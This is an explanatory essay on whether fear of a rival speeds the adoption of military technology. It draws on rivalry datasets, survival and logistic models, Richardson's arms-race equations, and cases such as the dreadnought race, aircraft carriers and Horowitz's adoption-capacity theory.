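# Does Fear of Falling Behind a Rival Speed Up the Adoption of Military Technology?

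## What the question means and how it can be tested

Armed forces adopt a technology when they acquire it and organise themselves to use it. Some do this within a few years of the technology's first appearance, others take decades, and many never do. One popular explanation for the difference is that a government hurries to get a new weapon to its troops when it believes a rival has that weapon, or soon will, and fears falling behind. Historians often describe the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914 in roughly this way, and people who forecast military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to assume the same mechanism applies.

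In a January 2026 strategy memo, the US Department of War (2026) called military AI "a race", told its senior leaders that "speed wins", and ordered them to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables". The department wants the newest commercial AI models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. It also judged that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI.

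Yet the same memo describes the United States as already ahead. Fear of falling behind here means decision-makers' belief that a rival has, or will soon have, a military technology that their own state lacks or has less of. A leading state can hold that belief only about the future. Officials who want money or fewer rules also have a reason to talk about a race whether or not they are afraid, so such talk is weak evidence of fear. It also provides no evidence that any equipment has arrived.

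The claim to test is that, other things equal, a state whose leaders fear falling behind a rival will field a military technology sooner than it would without that fear. Fielding means delivering working equipment to units that can use it.

### Four causes that look alike

People use "threat" and "fear" loosely for at least four conditions: a rival leads in the technology; two states are rivals in general, meaning that they have long seen each other as threatening competitors, regardless of who leads in the technology; a state has been attacked; or a state is currently at war.

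These causes predict different behaviour. If a rival's lead drives adoption, a state should speed up only once the rival has the technology. If general rivalry drives it, the state should adopt everything quickly, including weapons its rival has never bought. An attack should be followed by a burst of adoption, even if the attacker was a militia with no technological lead. War can speed up adoption without any fear of falling behind, even for the side with the better technology, because legislatures release money, officials waive procurement rules and soldiers find out within weeks what works.

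Real cases mix fear of falling behind with other pressures. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, report the common view that Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons because India had defeated it in 1971 and it needed an equaliser. By then the two countries had been enemies for more than twenty years, and India had far larger conventional forces. Pakistan was plainly afraid, but India did not test a nuclear device until 1974, so Pakistan could at most have forecast an Indian lead in nuclear technology.

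Statistical studies can separate some of this if they are designed to. In his doctoral dissertation, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, Craig (2020) used separate variables for how many rivals a state had, how many of those rivals already had a military unit for computer network operations, and the cyber incidents the state had suffered, averaged over three years. He had no separate variable for an ongoing war. In *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, a dissertation on much the same subject, Blessing (2020) included the number and intensity of a state's armed conflicts in his main models, but no count of its rivals. The two studies could reach opposite conclusions about "threat" without contradicting each other, because they measure different things.

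### Adoption by which measure?

Adoption, the outcome, also needs a careful definition because it happens in stages. A government can announce a programme, fund it, equip a first unit, use the weapon in combat, and finally equip and train everyone it meant to. Years can pass between any two of these stages. The Department of War memo, which gave seven AI projects six months to produce a first demonstration, is an announcement. Even a project that meets the deadline will have shown its system only to a first set of users, not equipped a force with it.

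In a hypothetical case, the new technology is a robot that sits on the seabed and tracks submarines. Northland's main rival demonstrates it in public in year 0. Northland is poor, short of engineers and badly frightened. Southland is rich and has no particular enemy, but its navy likes the idea.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Northland, afraid | Southland, not afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces a programme | Year 1 | Year 4 |
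| Legislature funds it | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| First unit has working robots | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| First combat use | Year 8 | Never |
| All planned units equipped and trained | Year 21 | Year 12 |

If adoption is dated from announcements, the frightened state adopts three years earlier than the other. There is no difference if it is dated from the first equipped unit, and the frightened state is nine years behind if it is dated from full adoption. A date based on combat use mostly reflects the fact that Northland had a war. A list of owners in year 25 shows only that both states have the technology.

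Fear may still have sped up adoption in Northland, which might have needed thirty years without it. To test this, a researcher would need to compare Northland with a state that was as poor and as short of engineers but did not fear falling behind a rival. The example does show why researchers have to ask separately whether a state adopts a technology, how soon it starts, and how long it takes to reach full use. Fear could easily make a state start sooner without shortening the time it then needs to reach full use.

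Blessing accounts for this by dividing adoption into five stages. In *pre-adoption*, a military is still deciding. *Introduction* is the first installation of the innovation, usually in a limited form. *Modification* is a redesign, often to placate opponents inside the organisation, and *expansion* brings more people and money. At *full implementation*, the innovation has become routine, which for a new kind of force means having its own independent command. A military can skip stages. The whole process took more than 16 years on average. By his coding, the United States introduced its first cyber force in 1998 and reached full implementation in 2017, so either year is defensible as the date of American adoption.

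Some studies measure levels of adoption instead of dates. *To compete or strategically retreat?* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2025) compares how much of the reconnaissance-strike complex states had built. This complex is the combination of sensors, communications and precision weapons that lets a military find and hit distant targets quickly. A state can reach a high level by starting early, building fast, or having a large budget, so results about levels are only indirect evidence about speed.

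### How researchers measure rivalry

Political scientists have two main ways to decide which states are rivals. One is to work out what leaders thought. Thompson (1995) argued for identifying rivalries by decision-makers' perceptions instead of by the number of disputes between two states. In the version he later developed with Colaresi and Rasler, a strategic rivalry exists when decision-makers have singled out another state as a competitor and as an enemy that poses some actual or potential military threat. Both conditions are necessary. Israeli leaders may feel threatened by what happens on Lebanese soil, but they do not compete with the Lebanese state or worry much about its army. France and Germany have competed for leadership in Europe since 1955, but neither has feared the other's army.

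Researchers in this tradition search diplomatic history for signs of rivalry, such as official messages that treat another state as a threat or military exercises designed with it in mind. Thompson and Dreyer later listed 197 rivalries between 1494 and 2010. Territory was the main issue in 89 of them, but we can't infer from this which state was ahead in any technology.

The other way to identify rivals is to count their clashes. Diehl and Goertz classed two states as rivals when they had enough militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) within a given period. Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, extended that work through 2001 and added criteria beyond the density of disputes. Counts are easier for other researchers to check than judgements about what leaders think. But a state can fear a neighbour it has never clashed with, and Colaresi and colleagues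 point out that strategic rivalries can form without any militarised disputes. A measure built from past clashes also mixes general rivalry with attacks already suffered, which are two of the causes of adoption that need to be separated.

More recent data, described in *Peace data* (Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos 2021), use a five-level scale of relationships between states, from severe rivalry to security community, and cover 1900 to 2015. Craig used an earlier version, which took into account war plans, armed conflict, unresolved issues, broken communication and missing diplomatic recognition. He treated two states as rivals if their relationship fell in either of the two most hostile levels.

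None of these measures captures fear of falling behind. Even the perception-based lists record only that leaders saw an enemy, not whether they thought the enemy was ahead in guided bombs in a particular year. Rivalries also last for decades, while a single missile test can alarm a government overnight and a better intelligence report can calm it again. *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria, 2026), written for US defence planners, defines a threat as capability plus intention, and a rival as a threat with a history of hostile behaviour. Neither definition considers who is ahead. Echevarria also notes that rivalry research deals almost entirely with states and neglects alliances and armed groups. Most of these datasets would therefore miss a country's fear of a militia, even if that fear led it to buy anti-drone weapons.

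Counting the rival's actual weapons comes closer to measuring fear, but it doesn't capture what leaders believed about the rival. Colaresi and colleagues remark that, with hindsight, one can argue that the Soviet Union was much less competitive than it seemed, but leaders acted on how things looked at the time. Similarly, a researcher can know today which states had cyber units in 2005 without knowing what their rivals believed then.

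### Who has it, and how soon they got it

Researchers mostly use two statistical tools on this question. With *logistic regression* they estimate how the probability of having a technology varies with a state's characteristics. Craig had 194 states observed over 18 years, which makes 3,492 "country-years", and scored each one 1 if the state had a military cyber unit that year and 0 if it did not. The model has the form

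log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a 1 and each x is a characteristic such as wealth or number of rivals. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. If the coefficient on "one more rival" were 0.69, each extra rival would double the odds, and a state with a 10% probability would move to about 18%.

Coding a state as 1 in every year it has a unit is a sensible way to record which states have one, but it is poorly suited to studying how quickly they adopted it. A state that set up its unit in 2001 contributes seventeen 1s to data that end in 2017, while a state that did so in 2016 contributes two. Most of the early adopter's 1s come from years after it decided to set up the unit, and events in those years could not have caused that decision.

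A *survival model* deals with time directly. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance that a state which has not yet adopted does so in the next period. Suppose the hazard is 5% a year. The chance that a state is still without the technology after t years is 0.95 multiplied by itself t times, and this falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

If fear doubles the hazard to 10%, the median wait drops to about 6.6 years. After ten years, 65% of the frightened states and 40% of the calm ones have adopted the technology. After fifty years the figures are over 99% and 92%, so a researcher who looks only at those later figures will barely notice an effect that halved the median wait.

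The starting hazard also matters to forecasters. If it is 0.5% a year, doubling it cuts the median wait from about 138 years to about 69. After a decade, roughly 10% of frightened states would have adopted the weapon instead of 5%, so nearly all would still be without it even though fear had doubled the rate of adoption.

Survival models also use data on states that have not adopted yet, since each is known to have waited at least this long. Leaving these states out would make adoption look faster than it is. The most common version, the Cox model, lets the underlying hazard rise or fall over time in any pattern and estimates how much each characteristic multiplies it. Its basic form assumes that the multiplier stays constant over time, which is doubtful for a fear that wears off after two or three years.

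Blessing argues that logistic regression and basic survival models are both inadequate for a process with stages. He proposes a multistate survival model, which estimates a separate hazard for each move from one stage to another, so a cause can matter early in the process but not late. This model suits the present question better than any other available method, but it needs a lot of data.

Logistic regression can also estimate a yearly hazard if researchers delete every country-year after adoption and include the time elapsed. The choice between the two tools therefore matters less than which years researchers keep and when they start counting time. In Blessing's data, seven states, including the United States, Russia and China, had already left the pre-adoption stage when the record begins, so his models provide the least evidence about how the best-known competitors got started.

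### What gets in the way

The first problem is secrecy, which distorts the measures of both adoption and threat. Craig searched the websites of armed forces and defence ministries but not those of intelligence agencies, which rarely reveal their units. A state that discloses a unit five years after creating it will look like a late adopter. His data on attacks rely on publicly known incidents and lean towards English-language sources, so he warns that they may understate the link between threat and build-up in closed or non-English-speaking societies. These errors are probably not random, since states in bitter rivalries have the most reason for secrecy.

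There are also few adopters to study. Of the 155 states in Blessing's analysis, only 17 reached full implementation, and only seven passed through modification. An old rule of thumb in statistics calls for about ten events per explanatory variable. By that rule, 17 cases of full implementation would support only one or two variables, but a test would need to distinguish four kinds of threat and also account for money.

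States with serious rivals are often rich or powerful as well, which makes the effect of rivalry hard to separate from the effect of wealth. *Who Gets Smart?*, a study of precision-guided bombs covering 1960 to 2017, found that internal and external security threats made states more likely to acquire them, and that wealth and economic capacity also appeared fundamental. If researchers leave wealth out, they will attribute its effect to rivalry. But a threat may itself lead a state to build up its industry, and controlling for wealth then removes part of the effect they want to measure. Researchers also have to account for time, because technology spreads and cyber incidents multiply over the same years, so the two will rise together even if neither causes the other.

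The effect of rivalry is also hard to separate from the effect of war. According to *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008), strategic rivals opposed each other in 58 of 75 wars, so an apparent effect of rivalry on adoption may come from the fighting.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because arming creates rivals. A state that builds long-range missiles alarms its neighbours, who turn hostile, and the dataset then shows a well-armed state surrounded by enemies. Craig found that cyber capabilities go together with more cyber attacks. Researchers usually address this problem by lagging the variables, for instance by using last year's rivalries to predict this year's adoption. This may not solve the problem, because weapons programmes run for years before the first unit forms, and neighbours often hear about them early. Hostility that shows up a year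 before adoption may still be a reaction to the programme.

Unlike the datasets, case histories can draw on archives that sometimes record what leaders believed and when. But historians tend to write about arms races that happened, so anyone who reads only those histories will find frightened leaders and rapid fielding nearly every time. A fair test also needs frightened governments that fielded the technology late or never, and governments that adopted it quickly with no rival to fear. The most useful cases are those in which faulty intelligence convinced leaders that a rival was ahead when it was not, because they separate the effect of fear from the effect of the rival's actual capability.

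## The case that rivalry sets the pace

Kenneth Waltz gave this view its best-known theoretical basis in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains states' behavior mainly by how power is distributed among them. Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states, each must ensure its own survival, and a state that ignores what its competitors do may be conquered or pushed around. He concluded that competing states copy the military innovations of whichever country is strongest and most inventive, so that their weapons and even their strategies come to look alike over time.

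Armies could come to look alike in two ways. Leaders may copy a rival's weapon because it frightens them. Or some states may copy it for any reason, even by chance, while those that did not copy it lose wars and disappear, much as badly run firms go bankrupt. Only fear would make a particular government hurry. Waltz did not say how quickly either process would happen. Dall'Agnol (2024) points out in *Threat, Development and Innovation* that Waltz did not intend his theory to explain the policies of particular states. Dall'Agnol holds that threat and military innovation have a strong positive link, but he offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

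Resende-Santos (2007) used archival research to examine the argument in a book on how Argentina, Brazil and Chile rebuilt their armies on European lines. They copied a way of organising an army, with conscription, trained reserves, professional officers, and a general staff that planned wars in advance. In a review of the book, which the blog Far Outliers (2009) reproduces in *Prussianizing Latin American Armies*, Kirkendall agrees that Prussia's defeat of France in 1870–71 made the South Americans want to copy the Prussians. Kirkendall thinks the book's main achievement is to show how far each country acted because it felt threatened by the other two.

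Chile began importing the Prussian military system wholesale in 1885, soon after it had beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific. In *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, Resende-Santos describes this as setting a standard that Chile's neighbours had to match. Argentina eventually tried to match it. In 1896 its war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past", and Argentina introduced conscription in 1901.

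Yet Argentina kept its old army for about a decade after Chile began its reforms, even though this hostile neighbour was visibly pulling ahead. Argentina was then one of the richest countries in the world, and Resende-Santos says in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* that lack of money did not cause the delay. A defender of the view that rivalry sets the pace can reply that Argentina's leaders only became afraid in the 1890s, as the border dispute with Chile grew worse. That may be right, but the reply works only if historians can date the fear using evidence other than the reform it is supposed to explain.

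### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of states A and B, and dx/dt is how fast A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B, so a larger k means that A adds more for each unit B holds. Richardson called −ax "fatigue", because the arms a country already has burden it and discourage it from adding more. The constant g is "grievance", the hostility or ambition that would lead A to arm even if B had no arms. For B, the constants l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

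Suppose A and B each spend 100 a year on arms, and B suddenly goes up to 140. Let a and b be 0.2, and g and h be 10. If reactions are weak (k = l = 0.1), A's spending rises in the first year by

0.1 × 140 − 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 4.

If reactions are three times as strong (k = l = 0.3), it rises by

0.3 × 140 − 0.2 × 100 + 10 = 32.

Repeating the calculation year by year gives these figures:

| Year | Weak reaction: A | B | Gap | Strong reaction: A | B | Gap |
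|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 140 | 40 | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 1 | 104 | 132 | 28 | 132 | 152 | 20 |
| 2 | 106.4 | 126 | 19.6 | 161.2 | 171.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 107.7 | 121.4 | 13.7 | 190.3 | 195.3 | 5 |

In this symmetrical case the gap shrinks each year by the fraction a + k, which is 30% with weak reactions and 50% with strong ones. The model therefore predicts that a state that reacts more strongly catches up sooner. The race settles down only if the fatigue outweighs the reactions. With weak reactions, kl is smaller than ab and both states drift back to 100, but with strong reactions kl is larger and both keep climbing without limit.

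But x is an amount of arms, and nothing in the equations corresponds to taking up a new kind of weapon. They also can't isolate fear of falling behind. The reaction and fatigue terms can be rearranged:

ky − ax = k(y − x) − (a − k)x

On the left, A reacts to everything B owns, even when A is ahead, while on the right, A reacts to the gap between them. Both are the same equation, so fitting it to spending data cannot show which reaction A's leaders had in mind.

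Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. He found that spending grew exponentially and took this as support for the model. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why this is weak evidence. Spending could also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry that wants orders, or because both sides are responding to a third party.

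Later attempts to estimate the reaction terms directly have mostly been unsuccessful. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan were a more promising case, with signs of a steady action-reaction process between 1962 and 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' military spending was linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model requires.

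Smith also warns that researchers can choose freely among measures, time lags and control variables, and can keep searching until they find an equation that confirms what they already believed. Even so, strikingly few have succeeded. Defenders of the view can fairly answer that a defence budget is largely wages, fuel and upkeep, and could stay flat while a government rushed one new weapon into service. If so, spending data can't support their view either.

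### How a threat gets past the generals

Armed forces have reasons to resist new weapons, which can threaten careers, budgets and familiar ways of working. Anyone who thinks rivalry sets the pace therefore has to explain how a foreign threat overcomes this resistance. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and argues that civilians intervene. In quiet times, politicians leave military planning to the officers and little changes. When danger grows, politicians ask what the plans are and overrule the ones they don't like, often with help from a maverick officer who knows the subject.

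British air defence is the best example. The air staff had favoured bombers, but at the end of 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, pushed to give fighters priority. British scientists first detected an aircraft by radio in a field trial near Daventry in February 1935. Four and a half years later, when war came in September 1939, Britain had a working national system of about twenty radar stations along the coast.

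Stephen Rosen disputed this reading in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that air force officers had been working on fighter defence since the First World War, well before ministers took an interest. If he is right, fear of Germany sped up something the service already knew how to do, rather than forcing it on an unwilling organisation. France also fits poorly with a simple version of the view, because it shared a land border with Germany and its army's doctrine still hardly changed.

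In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista showed that two sides of the same rivalry could respond to it differently. American weapons tended to start with scientists and officers in laboratories and programme offices, who saw a technical possibility, built support among colleagues, and then promoted it to Congress and the public, often by pointing to a Soviet threat. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged initiative from below. Soviet laboratories did preparatory work, but a large programme usually had to wait until the leadership saw what the Americans were doing and ordered a response. The leadership could then mobilise enormous resources.

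The Soviet atomic bomb fits Evangelista's pattern, because a rival's lead set the pace. The wartime project was small, but two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria with first claim on people and materials. The first test came four years later, in August 1949, with considerable help from espionage. On the American side, by Evangelista's account, the rival mattered more in winning support for programmes than in starting them.

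### Two tests across many countries

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor argues more broadly that foreign threats can weaken domestic opposition to new technology. New technology creates losers as well as winners, and Georgia Tech quotes him as saying that the losers "resort to politics to slow innovation". He calls the conditions that favor innovation "creative insecurity". *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), Glimpse of the Book's review of his book, quotes him defining this as the amount by which foreign military or economic threats exceed the dangers of rivalries at home. When foreign threats are the greater danger, a government has reason to fund science and education over the objections of entrenched interests, because innovation lets it build its own weapons or earn the foreign currency to buy them.

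In a keynote talk for the Innovation Growth Lab, Taylor (2018) compared countries' innovation rates between 1975 and 1995 with five levels of militarised action, from none through threats and displays of force to war. Higher levels went with higher innovation. But the scale on Taylor's chart stops at a correlation of 0.35, and even that would account for only about 12% of the differences between countries. Such correlations also leave out other causes. Israel and Taiwan, for example, were in danger, but they also had American backing and well-educated populations. The comparison also measures a country's general inventiveness, including civilian work, rather than how quickly its army gets new weapons.

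Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, do study adoption, and on a much larger scale. They used data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, and measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones. They wanted to know whether adoption speeds up everywhere when power is spread more evenly among states, which they expected to make the world more competitive. Their measure of concentration was

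√[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where n is the number of states and s is each state's share of world power, an average of its shares of population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything.

The main estimate is that a drop of one in this index would raise the yearly growth rate of adoption by about 34 percentage points. By that estimate, a typical drop, from 0.28 to 0.24, raises growth from 4.26% to about 5.6% a year, nearly a third faster. In a separate analysis of worldwide averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the year-to-year variation in the pace of adoption. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

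Milner and Solstad's finding is the best statistical evidence for a link between international competition and the speed of adoption, but it has two weaknesses. First, the concentration of power has the same value for every country in a given year. The main analysis therefore has 82,567 observations but fewer than 200 separate values of the supposed cause, which makes the result less certain than the sample size suggests. Second, the study measures how power is distributed, not whether states fear falling behind. When power is concentrated, most states are far behind the leaders. If being behind were enough to make states hurry, adoption should speed up in those periods, but Milner and Solstad found that it slows down. Their result fits competition between near-equals better.

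They also included growth in military spending by a country's neighbours and, weighted by distance, by the great powers, which is a closer measure of that particular country's fears. This growth was also associated with faster adoption, but a typical increase added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, compared with 1.3 points for concentration. The effect of a country's own wars was unclear.

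None of the twenty technologies is a weapon. The list in the *Online Appendix* includes tractors, lorries, steel furnaces, mobile phones and cash machines. Some of these matter in war, and when televisions and cash machines, which have little military use, were left out, the estimated effect of concentration grew by about 20%. One would expect this if countries adopted technology partly for defence. But Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may apply less well to technology such as missile guidance, because the countries that have it try to keep it from others.

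Their case history shows the mechanism more clearly. Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Parliament soon agreed to large public investment, and Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The military uses of railways were already well known in Sweden, and no country had just overtaken it in building them, but Europe now looked more dangerous. The case is therefore good evidence that a threatening environment can end a long delay, but not that a rival's lead in the technology can.

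### The dreadnought race

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the usual example. Britain laid down HMS *Dreadnought* on 2 October 1905 and had it in service by December 1906. Its ten twelve-inch guns and steam turbines made every older battleship look obsolete. Britain already had a rule that its fleet should match the next two largest combined, which Smith cites as a real example of Richardson's reaction term. Germany, which had been expanding its navy since 1898 with Britain in mind, now needed dreadnoughts of its own.

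| Navy and first dreadnought | Laid down | Completed or commissioned | Months after HMS *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, *Nassau* | July 1907 | October 1909 | 34 |
| United States, *Michigan* | December 1906 | January 1910 | 37 |
| Brazil, *Minas Geraes* (built in Britain) | April 1907 | January 1910 | 37 |
| Austria-Hungary, *Viribus Unitis* | July 1910 | December 1912 | 72 |
| Italy, *Dante Alighieri* | June 1909 | January 1913 | 73 |
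| France, *Courbet* | September 1910 | November 1913 | 83 |

The order in which the countries in the table got their first dreadnought does not match how much they feared a rival's lead at sea. Germany was first, but only by three months. Congress authorised the American ships in March 1905, before work on *Dreadnought* began, so they were not a reaction to it. Brazil's rivals, Argentina and Chile, had no dreadnoughts, so Brazil was trying to get ahead. France was a bitter enemy of Germany but took nearly seven years, partly because its main fear was the German army.

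Fear had a much clearer effect on the number of ships built. From 1908 Germany began building four dreadnoughts or battlecruisers (faster ships with equally heavy guns but thinner armour) a year. In March 1909 the British Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17 of them by spring 1912, and possibly 21. The public campaigned under the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government, which had ordered two ships the year before, ordered eight. All eight were in service by the end of 1912. Germany had only nine in spring 1912, and the lead Britain had feared never arrived, as with the supposed missile gap fifty years later.

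The 1909 scare did not make the ships quicker to build, though. *Bellerophon*, which Britain laid down in December 1906, took about 26 months to enter service. *Orion*, one of the eight ships ordered during the scare, took about 25. *Dreadnought* itself took only 14 months because the navy had stockpiled materials and taken gun turrets meant for two other battleships, and Britain built it when no rival had such a ship in service.

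When war began in August 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships in service and Germany had 13 or 14, depending on whether one counts a ship commissioned in the last days of July. The race had already slowed. In 1912 Germany dropped from four new ships a year to two or three, and its army was taking a growing share of the money, which is roughly what Richardson meant by fatigue. Historians also disagree about how far Germany drove British decisions. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert have argued that tight budgets and older worries about France and Russia shaped the navy's plans in the *Dreadnought* years. Even in this classic case, the evidence that rivalry led to more ships is better than the evidence that it brought the first ones sooner.

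### What should be visible if the view is right

If fear of falling behind a rival really sets the pace, the record on other weapons should show most of the following:

1. States become more likely to start adopting a weapon after a rival gets it, or after their leaders come to believe it soon will. A similar advance by a friendly country has a smaller effect.
2. The hurry is specific. A rival's new missiles speed up work on missiles or on defences against them, and don't simply raise spending on everything.
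3. Among states with similar wealth and skills, the frightened ones field the weapon sooner.
4. False alarms work as well as true ones while leaders believe them, and programmes lose urgency when better intelligence arrives.
5. Documents show leaders worrying about the rival before they commit to a programme. Worries that appear only once the programme needs money count for much less.
6. Delivery speeds up as well as decisions. A weaker version of the view could survive if fear only brought forward the start, but it would then have trouble explaining cases such as the slow spread of precision strike, where states had decades to catch up and many did not.

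## The case that capacity and access set the pace

Many states have watched a rival pull ahead in some weapon and still gone decades without fielding it themselves. Political scientists who start from such cases look less at what governments fear than at what they can afford, organise and obtain. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) argued that to take up a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

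The theory covers major changes in how leading armed forces fight, rather than single machines. The adoption period begins at the *demonstration point*, when the first user's actions make the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to other states. For the atomic bomb, this was the attack on Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, try to counter it, rely on an ally that has it, or stay neutral.

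Horowitz calls the money needed to adopt a technology its *financial intensity* and judges it mainly by the cost per unit. He rates it lower if the technology also has civilian uses. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he gives the example of railways, which moved nineteenth-century armies but spread quickly because businesses wanted to ship goods.

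*Organisational capital*, the ability to change, is harder to measure. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's book describes his three indicators:

- how narrowly a force defines its main task, which he judges from internal documents (the US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army does)
- how much the force spends on experiments, which he takes from budgets
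- how old the organisation is, counting from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, on the assumption that older organisations are more rigid

To judge how much organisational capital an innovation requires, he looks at the force that used it first.

The theory predicts that an innovation will spread more slowly, and that fewer states will attempt it, the more money or reorganisation it takes. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Innovations that upset careers and routines can handicap those same states, whose successful forces are often set in their ways, and favour smaller or younger rivals. Horowitz tests this on four cases:

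| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few states, slowly |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Mostly major powers |
| Dreadnought fleets | Medium | Medium | More states, with newcomers gaining on the leader |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Young armed groups more than old, successful ones |

These predictions rank technologies by how quickly they should spread. For example, the theory predicts that carriers should spread more slowly than battleships, but not how many years either should take.

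Horowitz includes the threats a state faces among the influences on its choices, but he thinks they can at best predict which states will try to adopt something, not which will succeed. He also warns that threats are hard to observe directly, so researchers may infer a threat from the arms purchases it is supposed to explain.

### Aircraft carriers, from ship to way of fighting

HMS *Argus*, which joined the Royal Navy in September 1918, was the first carrier with a full-length flight deck. The American *Langley* and the Japanese *Hosho* followed in 1922, and both navies had British help. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*, the first American carrier plans were based on the work of Stanley Goodall, a naval engineer Britain lent to the US Navy in 1917. From 1921 a British mission of about thirty people trained Japanese naval airmen, and a British pilot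 made the first landing on *Hosho* in 1923.

So the carrier spread to two more navies in four years, but carrier warfare, in which aircraft from several carriers are the fleet's main weapon, took much longer. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. On 7 December 1941, six Japanese carriers launched 350 aircraft at Pearl Harbor and disabled most of the US Pacific Fleet's battleships. That attack fits Horowitz's definition of a demonstration point much better than anything in 1918, and it came 23 years after *Argus*.

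Britain had a large early lead in naval aviation but had fallen far behind the United States and Japan by the start of the Second World War, Tsukamoto writes in *Naval Air Operation*. Organisation explains much of this change. In 1918 Britain transferred its naval aircraft and pilots to the new Royal Air Force. According to Tsukamoto, the air force kept overseeing the design and production of carrier aircraft even after Britain set up a Fleet Air Arm in 1924, and the navy lost interest. The US Navy kept its own aviation bureau. After 1925 it gave command of carriers and air stations only to airmen, which gave ambitious young officers a reason to learn to fly. Japan created a Naval Aviation Department in 1927 and a carrier division in 1928, which let its crews train regularly with the rest of the fleet.

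Rivalry also played a part in this history. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton*, the American and Japanese navies began to see each other as their most likely enemy within two years of 1905. Japan's fear of falling behind grew when the Washington naval treaty of 1922 fixed its battleship strength below that of the United States. Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, concludes that this perceived inferiority first pushed Japan towards carriers and that organisational change then accelerated the process. But the American lead that Japan feared was in battleships, and that fear helped to speed up work on carriers, in which the Americans were no further along.

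Britain had more potential enemies than either, since it had to plan for war with Germany, Italy and Japan. It also feared air raids on London, and preparing for them competed with carriers for money. Fearing several threats at once may therefore have slowed Britain's adoption of carriers.

Some of the British "lag" may not have been a failure. *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020), which compares the British and American carrier programmes, disputes the assumption that well-run navies will converge on one proper use of a new technology. In November 1940, a year before Pearl Harbor, British carrier aircraft disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto.

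The theory fits the period after 1945 better. The Soviet Union tried for decades to develop carrier warfare and failed, despite one of the most intense rivalries in history. Its first carrier able to launch conventional fighter jets entered service only as the country was collapsing. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to get good at them. By November 2025 it had three carriers, the newest with electromagnetic catapults.

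Most navies have not tried to copy the Americans. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, another review of the book, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes that they have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The number of non-adopters also depends on how adoption is defined. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz seems to count only a full American-style carrier group as success, which would make France a non-adopter even though it operates the *Charles de Gaulle*, a nuclear-powered carrier with catapults.

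### Why stolen designs may not be enough

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that latecomers can no longer catch up in the most advanced weapons by copying the leader. Many scholars once assumed that copying gave latecomers an "advantage of backwardness" because it spared them the years and money the leader had spent on development. The paper compares Imperial Germany, which soon built a big-gun battleship comparable to *Dreadnought*, with China, which has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard.

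Their explanation is complexity. Horowitz notes that an F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts. Suppose that some of an aircraft's parts must all work for it to fly safely, and that each works 99.9% of the time. If there are ten such parts and they fail independently, the aircraft works 99% of the time. If there are a thousand, the figure is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Every part therefore has to be far better than in a simple machine. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Software adds to the problem. In War on the Rocks, they use a rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code, which would mean almost 6,000 per million, and a modern fighter has millions of lines.

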